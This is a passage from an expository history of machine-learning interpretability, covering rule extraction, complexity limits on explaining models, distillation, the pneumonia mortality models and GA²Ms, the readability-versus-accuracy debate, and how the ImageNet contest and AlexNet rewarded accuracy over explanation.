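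The field also had practical failings. In *Quo vadis?*, Diederich, Tickle and Geva looked back after two decades and found that rule extraction had significant applications but was still generally absent from data-mining tools. The obstacles they named included a lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark data sets.

### Which questions are hard to answer

There may also be mathematical limits. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compared kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single output. The models had on-off inputs and a yes-or-no output.

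The "2 of 3" unit illustrates these questions. Suppose its first two inputs are on and its third is off, so that it fires. The smallest change that would reverse the output is turning off one of the two active inputs. The first two inputs are a *sufficient reason* for the output because together they make the unit fire whatever the third input is, and neither would do so alone. If we know only that the first input is on, the unit fires in three of the four possible combinations of the other two.

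In the table, "easy" means that a method exists whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no such method works for all models of that kind, assuming conjectures that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear scores | Networks with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses the output? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
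| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| How many completions give a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

For a linear score, the smallest change is easy to find. A program ranks the inputs by how far flipping each one would push the score towards the other answer, then flips them in that order until the output changes. This method doesn't work for networks in general, because the effect of flipping one input depends on the others. Barceló and colleagues also showed that a network can reproduce any circuit of logical operations, since a single unit can perform NOT or AND and combinations of these can do the rest. Questions about networks therefore include questions about arbitrary logical formulas, which computer scientists have long known to be hard.

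Trees and linear scores are easier to analyze than networks, as most people would have expected, but neither has the advantage on every question. Counting completions exactly is as hard for linear scores as for networks, but an approximate count is easy for linear scores and not for networks.

Craven and Shavlik had run into the same difficulty with TREPAN in 1996. They did not let it use a feature in more than one "or"-type question on the same path, because otherwise inventing a case that satisfied all the questions could mean solving a hard logic problem.

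These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every network, but the networks that training produces may be much easier to convert than the hardest ones. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that efficiently turns a network into a decision tree if the network's internal activity already represents the tree's steps in a simple linear form. Whether real networks meet this condition is an empirical question.

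The proofs also don't explain why the lag grew, because networks with only a few layers are already hard in this sense. Barceló and colleagues found a finer measure on which, for example, networks of 36 layers are harder than networks of 6, but this result depends on another unproved assumption and on limits to the precision of the weights.

A model can be easy for a program to analyze but hard for a person to understand. A program can quickly find the smallest change to the input that reverses the output of a decision tree with a million questions, but the tree is still unreadable. Barceló and colleagues accept this and do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

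### The return of the idea as distillation

By the time deep networks became common, few people used the term "rule extraction", but Browne and Swift note that similar methods had survived under names such as "knowledge distillation". In distillation, researchers train one model on the probabilities that another model outputs, which carry more information than the correct answers alone. A network might give a badly written 3 a 70 per cent chance of being a 3 and a 25 per cent chance of being an 8, and the second model learns from both numbers.

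Frosst and Hinton, at Google Brain, used distillation to train soft decision trees. They thought it wise to give up trying to understand a deep network through its hidden units, and wanted a tree that copied the network's input-output behaviour but worked "in a completely different way". At each branch, a soft tree uses a weighted sum of all the inputs to calculate a probability of going right, rather than a definite yes or no. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. To explain a classification, a reader follows the most probable path and looks at the weights used at each step.

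On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21 per cent of the test images correctly. A soft tree eight questions deep reached 94.45 per cent when trained on the correct answers alone and 96.76 per cent when it also learned from the network. Distillation recovered about half of the lost accuracy, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On a set of capital letters described by simple measurements, distillation raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, while the group of networks it learned from reached 95.9 per cent.

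Some of the questions were readable. At one node that separated 3s from 8s, the weights highlighted the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on positions from the game Connect Four, the first question separated games with pieces at the edges from games with pieces in the centre. But a question that weighs every pixel in an image takes far more interpretation than TREPAN's "at least 2 of these 3", and fully explaining how the tree classified one digit requires up to eight such questions. Averaging over all the leaves gave slightly better accuracy, but Frosst and Hinton decided against it because an explanation would then have had to cover every node in the tree.

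They proposed using the tree in place of the network, so that the tree's weights explain its own decisions. They reported the tree's accuracy but not how often it agreed with the network. In Zhou's terms, this is extraction using a network rather than for one. Browne and Swift ask why anyone should use deep learning if a simpler model can capture the network's decisions. In these experiments the tree could not, so a user who wanted readable decisions had to accept more errors.

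## The pneumonia models: an accurate network set aside for a readable one

Researchers in Pittsburgh had faced the same choice in the 1990s, when the Cost-Effective Health Care project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then admit those patients and treat the others at home, which costs far less. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use. A rule learner, a program that derives if-then rules from data, had learned that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The networks had almost certainly learned the same thing, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

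### Eight models and 14,199 patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11 per cent of the patients died. Each record had 46 variables, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

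The neural network took a day to train but had only eight hidden units and about 600 weights. Even so, Cooper and colleagues warned that it was difficult to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the data.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues showed in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to a model's usefulness. When they counted all mistakes equally, the learned rules were right about 89.9 per cent of the test patients. But the rules classed nearly everyone as low-risk, including 422 of the 451 patients who died. The researchers then counted a death in the low-risk group as 30 times worse than a survivor in the high-risk group. Accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent, but only 15 of the 1,521 patients now classed as low-risk died. The project's doctors wanted a death rate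 of about 1 per cent in that group, so they needed the less accurate rules.

Cooper and colleagues therefore looked at the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. Among the safest 30 per cent or so, the death rate was below 1.5 per cent for every model. For any share from 10 to 60 per cent, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. No model's error rate differed significantly from that of logistic regression, a weighted score that a standard formula converts into a probability. The researchers calculated that confirming even the clearest difference would take more than 27,000 patients.

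The large accuracy gap that people usually quote between the network and logistic regression comes from different data. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who suffered the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They report an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on those data, but a difference of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

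*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the figures behind the larger gap. The study had 2,287 patients, and its models predicted severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care as well as death. Oddly, logistic regression did worse with more training data. Its AUC was 0.829 after training on 800 patients but 0.774 after training on 1,601, and the researchers thought its method of choosing variables might be the cause. The rule learner reached 0.851 and the best network 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the rules over the network would therefore have reduced accuracy only slightly, though the rules were not necessarily easy to read, since the rule learner's models in the 1997 study had between 90 and 427 rules each.

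### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight into intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. As an invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 5 per cent die in intensive care, compared with 11 per cent of all patients. For asthmatic patients, the hospital records show only the 5 per cent rate, so a model trained on them correctly predicts that these patients will do well in hospital. If a doctor takes this as a reason to send them home, their risk rises to 20 per cent.

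In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that fails here. All their patients had been in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying there would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this by sending randomly chosen patients home, because some would have been severely ill, making the trial unethical.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error either. Asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive treatment, so a model that had learned the misleading pattern would score better than one that hadn't. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) argued that even with data from a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, a model would not be safe to use until an expert had understood and edited it.

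The project could have corrected the network's treatment of asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients. The greater worry was errors that nobody had found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive more aggressive treatment, and the network might then have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but people could see its weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive. The project decided to go ahead only with models that people could read in this way.

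That is how Caruana, who had worked on the original studies, and his co-authors described the decision about twenty years later. Neither the 1995 paper on the rule learner nor the 1997 comparison mentions the asthma rule. The reason they give for wanting small models is more ordinary. Doctors would have less data to enter and might not need a computer. Ambrosino and colleagues wanted a model that a doctor could work through on paper, and one of the eight models in the 1997 study came close, with nine variables and ten parameters.

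### Generalized additive models

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that they hoped would be both readable and accurate. For a yes-or-no outcome, a generalized additive model (GAM) has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

where *p* is the probability of death, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the patient's measurements, and *β*₀ is a constant that sets the baseline risk. In logistic regression, each *f* is just a weight times the measurement, as in the lender's formula. In a GAM, each *f* can be a curve of any shape, and training finds the shape. Caruana and colleagues built the curves out of small decision trees. They repeated the training on 100 random samples of the patients to see how much each curve varied, and showed the variation as error bars.

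A doctor reads the model as a set of graphs, one for each variable. The height of each curve is the amount added to the risk score. The curve for age is flat until 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. If all the other terms are zero, an 86-year-old scores −1.85, which is a risk of about 14 per cent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one more point and raises the risk to about 30 per cent.

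A sum of separate curves cannot represent a variable whose effect depends on another variable, as in the earlier example where the output is 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms of the form *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) for some pairs of variables and called the result a GA²M. The program fits the single-variable curves first, then ranks all 1,035 pairs by how much they help to explain the remaining errors and keeps the best ones. Here it kept ten, which gave the model 56 terms. Each pair appears as a coloured grid with one variable along each side. The grid for age and cancer shows that the youngest patients had the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rose with age among those without it.

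The GA²M also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but the mistake was visible in a graph. An expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Every graph is centred on zero, so deleting one does not shift the predictions overall. The graphs also showed possible errors that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk too, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had such an odd shape that the researchers went back to the data. They found that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database used zero for any value that was normal or missing.

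Caruana and colleagues compared the models' AUC on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. Random forests and LogitBoost are hard to read because each combines many decision trees.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
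| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on the other task. But the table does not include a neural network, so it does not show that the GA²M matched the kind of model the project had rejected.

The second task also shows that a model becomes harder to read as it grows. The task had 3,956 variables, and the GA²M had more than 4,000 terms, too many to examine one by one. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at three patients and listed the six terms that added most to each one's risk. By Lipton's definitions, the model was still decomposable, since each term's graph had a meaning, but no longer simulatable.

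The graphs are faithful because they are the model itself. They do not explain why asthma lowers the predicted risk, which only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatic patients could work out. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the graphs as cause and effect, because a curve can change when researchers add or remove other variables, as the vaccination weight can in Lipton's flu example.

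### Whether readability costs accuracy

The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accurate prediction generally requires complex methods rather than simple, readable ones. He had invented random forests, which usually predict much better than a single decision tree but are far harder to follow.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for readability. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables of variables that are meaningful in themselves, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that deep networks often do no better on such data than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She criticises a well-known DARPA chart for showing a smooth trade-off without any data behind it. In her own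 work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. Her team improved accuracy much more by reading the models, which helped them notice and correct problems in the data.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, with a model of three rules. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

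- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The two models had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This is good evidence that courts gain little from a secret formula, but weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. Other studies she cites are more relevant, because they found that standard machine-learning methods were also about as accurate as readable models at predicting new arrests.

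The theoretical case for Rudin's view uses another idea from Breiman's article. He pointed out that very different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may be nearly as good as the best. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one. If this set is large, it may well include a model that people can read. One sign of a large set is that very different kinds of model perform about equally well. The eight models of 1997 did so on the pneumonia data, with nearly the same error rates.

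A good simple model may still be hard to find. The method that produced the three rules, CORELS, looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules)

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is worth having only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Even for a fairly small data set, there are so many possible lists that checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that, since researchers can now find the Rashomon set itself, there is often no excuse for still using black boxes.

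The argument is much weaker for images, because the different kinds of model do not perform equally well. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains in accuracy there, but maintains that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. She, Chaofan Chen and others developed a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. A user can see which parts the network matched, but the network judges their similarity with ordinary deep layers, which are as hard to read as any others. Frosst and Hinton's tree for handwritten digits was more readable than the network it copied, but much less accurate.

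Large neural networks write text far better than any known model that a person can read directly. Rudin's examples come from medicine, criminal justice, finance and similar fields, where the data are often tables. Readable models can therefore avoid the need for explanation in many important decisions, but not in the areas where neural networks have advanced most.

### Whether people make better decisions with a readable model

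Rudin and Caruana both expect people to notice more mistakes when they can see how a model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

The researchers recruited 1,250 participants online for the first experiment. Four groups used a model that priced apartments with a weighted score. The model had either two variables (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw the weights or did not. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same eight variables. The researchers had chosen apartments for which the two-variable and eight-variable models gave the same rounded prices in all but one case, so the four groups differed almost only in how the model looked.

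Participants practised on ten apartments and were then tested on twelve more. For each test apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-variable model were best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-variable model with its weights hidden. Departing from the predictions made their estimates less accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model's estimates were better than the participants' own. Participants still estimated prices more accurately with any of the four versions than with no model.

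The last two apartments were unusual. One was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models greatly overvalued it because they added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not, even though the $350,000 was on their screen. The other was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Again, people who saw the weights estimated the price less accurately, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

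The researchers ran a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten. The results were nearly the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was probably not the cause. The participants were members of the public who each received $2.50, whereas Caruana's group knew the subject and studied its model at length before anyone used it on patients. The experiments therefore cast doubt on showing people a model's weights while they make decisions, but they did not test whether experts can find errors by inspecting a model beforehand.

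Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights gave people too much to look at. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw any model. Those who then saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than similar participants in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the strange apartments. The fourth experiment returned to the original design, but some participants also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. Without the note, people who saw the weights were again less likely to correct the model's mistakes than people who could not see them, but with it they did about as well.

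## AlexNet and the reward for accuracy alone

The Pittsburgh researchers could choose a readable model because it was nearly as accurate as the network. In image recognition the difference was much larger. In 2012 AlexNet won the field's main contest with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and most researchers soon switched to networks of the same kind. The contest ranked entries by their errors, so entrants gained nothing in the ranking by explaining how their networks reached their answers.

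### The contest and its score

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge began in 2010. It used part of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs that paid workers had labelled over the internet. Entrants received about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, from breeds of dog to household objects. They ran their programs on 150,000 test images and sent the answers to the organisers' server. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers hid the test labels every year after the first, and that more than fifty institutions took part in the first five years.

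The usual measure was the top-5 error. A program named five categories for each photograph, and its answer counted as correct if the official label was among them. The rule was lenient because a photograph might show several things while the organisers had labelled only one.

A program that recognised a leopard by its spots would get the same credit as one that recognised it by the grass around it. In 2011 the organisers added a second task, in which a program also had to draw a box around the object, to test whether it had learned the object's appearance or only its surroundings. A correct box shows that the program can find the leopard, but the program may still have relied on the grass to name it.

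### Eight layers, then 152

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes a network with 650,000 units and eight layers of weights, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger set of 15 million images. The average of five networks trained without the extra images had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, the figure some histories give for AlexNet. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, which would still have won easily.

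| Year | Winner | Layers | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Six combined models using hand-designed features | – | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 8 | 15.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 152 | 3.57% |

A trained person has an error rate of about 5 per cent on the same task, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25 per cent, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

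Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that depth mattered because removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse, although none held more than 1 per cent of the network's parameters. This showed that the layers were needed, but not what they did. The paper similarly justifies most of its other design choices by how much each reduced the error. For example, scaling the responses of neighbouring units against one another reduced it by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers also expected to improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics cards] and bigger datasets". If they were right, the error could keep falling even if nobody understood the network any better.

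### Features without names

The 2012 runner-up started from features that people had designed. A well-known example is SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It divides a small patch of the image into a 4-by-4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square. That gives 128 numbers, and anyone who knows the method can say what each one measures. The runner-up's program combined measurements from patches all over the photograph into a list of statistics, and then trained classifiers on these lists. The lists were far too long for a person to work through a classification by hand. People could therefore understand the parts of these older systems and justify their design, but individual answers were hard to explain too.

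AlexNet learned its features, including the filters in its convolutional layers. These filters are small grids of weights that the network slides across its input, and each responds strongly wherever the input resembles its pattern of weights. A filter in the first layer covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. When printed as images, many of these first-layer filters show patterns that people can describe, such as stripes at a particular angle or blobs of colour.

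AlexNet's filters become hard to describe in words at the second layer. Each second-layer filter has 1,200 weights, which apply to the responses of 48 first-layer filters instead of to pixels, so the weights no longer form a picture. A third-layer filter has 2,304 weights, which apply to the responses of the second layer. Training did not reward a filter for matching an English word.

Some of the patterns that people could see in the network were not designed either. To fit the network onto two graphics cards, Krizhevsky and colleagues put half the filters on each and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers. In every training run, the first-layer filters on one card largely ignored colour, while those on the other responded mostly to colour.

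Before 2012, part of the field objected to neural networks because they offered too little understanding. In a prologue to the 2017 reissue of their paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that networks gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Their account may be one-sided, since they are describing opponents of an approach that later won out. If this account is accurate, reviewers had been rewarding understanding, and in this case they rejected a method that worked.

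### Why explanation had no contest of its own

The statistician David Donoho thinks that contests like ImageNet explain much of the success of machine learning. Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, describes the "common task framework", a name he took from the linguist Mark Liberman. It requires

- a public set of training data with the correct answers,
- competitors who all try to infer a rule for predicting those answers, and
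- a referee who runs each rule on hidden test data and automatically reports its score.

Donoho calls this framework, combined with a culture that values prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. It appealed to researchers because an unknown student could prove in an afternoon that a method was better than a famous laboratory's, and a gain of one point counted even if the student did not know what caused it.

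A similar contest for explanations would need a correct explanation for every test case. People can correctly label a photograph by looking at it, but nobody has a correct explanation of what a network computed, since that is what researchers were trying to discover. The fidelity scores from rule extraction were no substitute, because they compare only outputs. Experiments with people, such as the one on apartment prices, need hundreds of new participants for each comparison. The inventors of a method for picturing a network's features usually judged the pictures by eye, which *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls a major limitation of such work.

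Rule extraction had suffered from the same lack of evaluation techniques, but after 2012 researchers had much more to gain than before by working on accuracy rather than explanation.

### The Bitter Lesson

On this account, researchers neglected explanation because it was not rewarded. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), makes an argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that would apply even if explanation had been rewarded. He claims that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, he argues, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who scaled up search or learning instead.

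Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. In vision, researchers had looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, but Sutton writes that "today all this is discarded". If he is right, progress tends to remove the parts of a system that people understand best, because people put those parts there themselves. He adds that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about the contents of minds, which he considers hopelessly complex.

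Sutton's essay is two pages long and discusses only cases that fit its argument. Its lesson did not apply to the pneumonia data, where the readable models did as well as any. Even AlexNet is not a pure example. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose a convolutional network because its structure makes "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", such as that nearby pixels are related. Sutton allows for convolution as an exception, but it is still human knowledge about images. His argument is also about how to build a system. It gives no reason against studying a trained network afterwards, unless the network's contents are too complex to describe simply. Sutton asserts that they are, but does not argue for it.

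### What highly cited papers value

If researchers were rewarded for accuracy, they should cite it when they argue that their papers are important. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, noting every property presented as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them.

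| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

Interpretability is not among the six. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, 68 per cent did not mention any societal need, and 98 per cent did not mention possible harms. The share of papers with authors from companies rose from 24 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 per cent ten years later.

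The coding involved judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on individual values 87 per cent of the time, but after correcting for chance, their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate. They agreed much better on which values were most common overall, and the 96 per cent figure is too high for their disagreements to cast much doubt on it.

The study is good evidence about researchers' incentives but weaker evidence about how much they privately valued explanation. Conference papers have little space, so researchers mention what reviewers are likely to reward, and someone who emphasizes accuracy may also value understanding. The percentages also combine papers from before and after AlexNet, so they can't show that the contest changed anybody's priorities.

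*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) uses an earlier version of these results to argue that the preference for performance reinforces itself. Papers that report better scores influence what others work on next, which draws more research towards scores. It also points out that better performance has usually meant training larger models. On this view, the incentive that drew people away from explanation also made the models harder to explain.

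### Products that did not need reasons

Companies adopted the new networks quickly. By 2017, companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were using them widely, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues. One of the first products was Google's 2013 photo search, which let people find their own pictures by typing a word such as "beach".

Someone who searches for photos of beaches and gets a car park can see the mistake without knowing anything about the network, and loses only a second scrolling past it. An advertising company can also judge its models without explanations, by showing two groups of people advertisements chosen by two models and counting the clicks. Neither business had a user like the doctor with a pneumonia patient, who must decide whether to trust a prediction before finding out if it is right. The companies paying for much of the research therefore probably felt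 little pressure to supply reasons, though this is an inference from what their products needed, not something anyone measured.

Even photo search could go badly wrong. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the label, which dealt with the embarrassment without anyone having to find out why the network had made the error. People who are refused a loan or a job have a much stronger claim to an explanation, but image networks were not making those decisions in 2012.

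### Looking inside AlexNet

Explanation research continued during this period. In November 2013, about a year after the contest, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University published *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which presented a way to see what the middle layers of AlexNet responded to. They complained that without such understanding "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error".

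Their method runs the network backwards from a single response:

1. Run a photograph through the network and choose one strong response in the layer of interest.
2. Set all the other responses in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the layer's operations in reverse order. One of them, max-pooling, keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood, so the method records where each largest response was on the way up and puts it back there on the way down.
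4. Repeat for each lower layer until the result is an image made of pixels, which shows the pattern that caused the response.

Zeiler and Fergus reconstructed the image patterns that caused the nine strongest responses of each filter they examined in a slightly altered AlexNet. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. One filter in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, and the reconstructed patterns showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

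The pictures also revealed faults in AlexNet's design. Its first layer had many filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for anything in between, and its second layer showed artefacts because the first-layer filters moved across the image four pixels at a time. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and moved them two pixels at a time. The error of a single network fell from 18.2 to 16.5 per cent. Six networks combined reached 14.8 per cent, beating AlexNet's winning result without the extra training images AlexNet had used. Zeiler's new company, Clarifai, won the 2013 contest.

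This is the best evidence that the contest left some room for explanation. A researcher could look inside a network, understand something about it, and use that to get a better score. But the contest rewarded only the score. If the same pictures had shown why AlexNet confused two breeds of dog, without suggesting a way to lower the error, they would have earned no credit in the contest. Zeiler and Fergus also did not test whether trying different filter sizes at random would have produced the same improvement.

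A second experiment comes closer to explaining individual answers. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the network's answer changed. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the network answered "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response in the fifth layer was to writing on the car, but the network's answer depended most on a wheel. An accurate picture of what activates a filter may therefore still mislead someone who takes it as the reason for the answer.

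*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a network without max-pooling, and the Zeiler–Fergus method no longer produced sharp, recognisable images for that network's higher layers. The same paper supplied a replacement, so the setback was brief, but it supports the claim that models changed faster than the tools for explaining them. The designers of a new network needed only to show that it was accurate, and somebody then had to make the tools work again.

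### The argument over alchemy

In December 2017, five years after AlexNet, Ali Rahimi of Google complained that his field had come to depend on trial and error. He was accepting an award at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. Synced (2017), a technology news site, quotes him as saying that "machine learning has become alchemy". He conceded that alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services, but said that people were now building systems that affected health care and public debate.

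A few days later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they wanted better experiments more than they wanted mathematical theory. They complained that experimenting had come to mean "beating benchmarks" or trying things until they worked. They wanted controlled experiments of the kind physicists run, designed to find out why something happens. One of their examples was batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. They admired how amazingly well it worked, but nobody understood it. They also noted that practitioners adjust an architecture until the usual training method can handle it, so a faster method often does worse on it. This may make the usual method look better than it is.

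LeCun, then at Facebook, thought the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argues that engineers have nearly always been ahead of theorists. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He thinks this is because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once they have become useful. He also says the demand for theory led researchers to wrongly abandon neural networks for more than ten years, because they could not prove that training would succeed, although it worked in practice.

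The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests. LeCun agreed that the methods needed to be better understood, and Rahimi and Recht said they were not asking anyone to invent more slowly. LeCun's reply is strongest against a demand that methods be proved before they are used, which Rahimi and Recht had not made. His examples make a lag between use and theory look normal and perhaps temporary, but in all of them researchers eventually developed the theory. The people who developed thermodynamics also had the advantage that steam engines worked on the same principles for decades, while the leading image network went from 8 layers to 152 in three years.

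Both sides were mainly discussing why training works, which Lipton called algorithmic transparency. A complete theory of training would not by itself explain why a network had classed a patient's scan as cancer. Rahimi and Recht did welcome the "groundswell" of research on interpretability, fairness and safety.

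## The founding of explainable AI in 2016: DARPA's programme and European law

Interpretability research already had a large sponsor when Rahimi and Recht welcomed its growth in December 2017. In August 2016, DARPA had invited proposals for a four-year programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence, whose abbreviation, XAI, became the usual name for the field. That April, the European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which some researchers took to give people a right to have automated decisions explained.

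### What DARPA asked for

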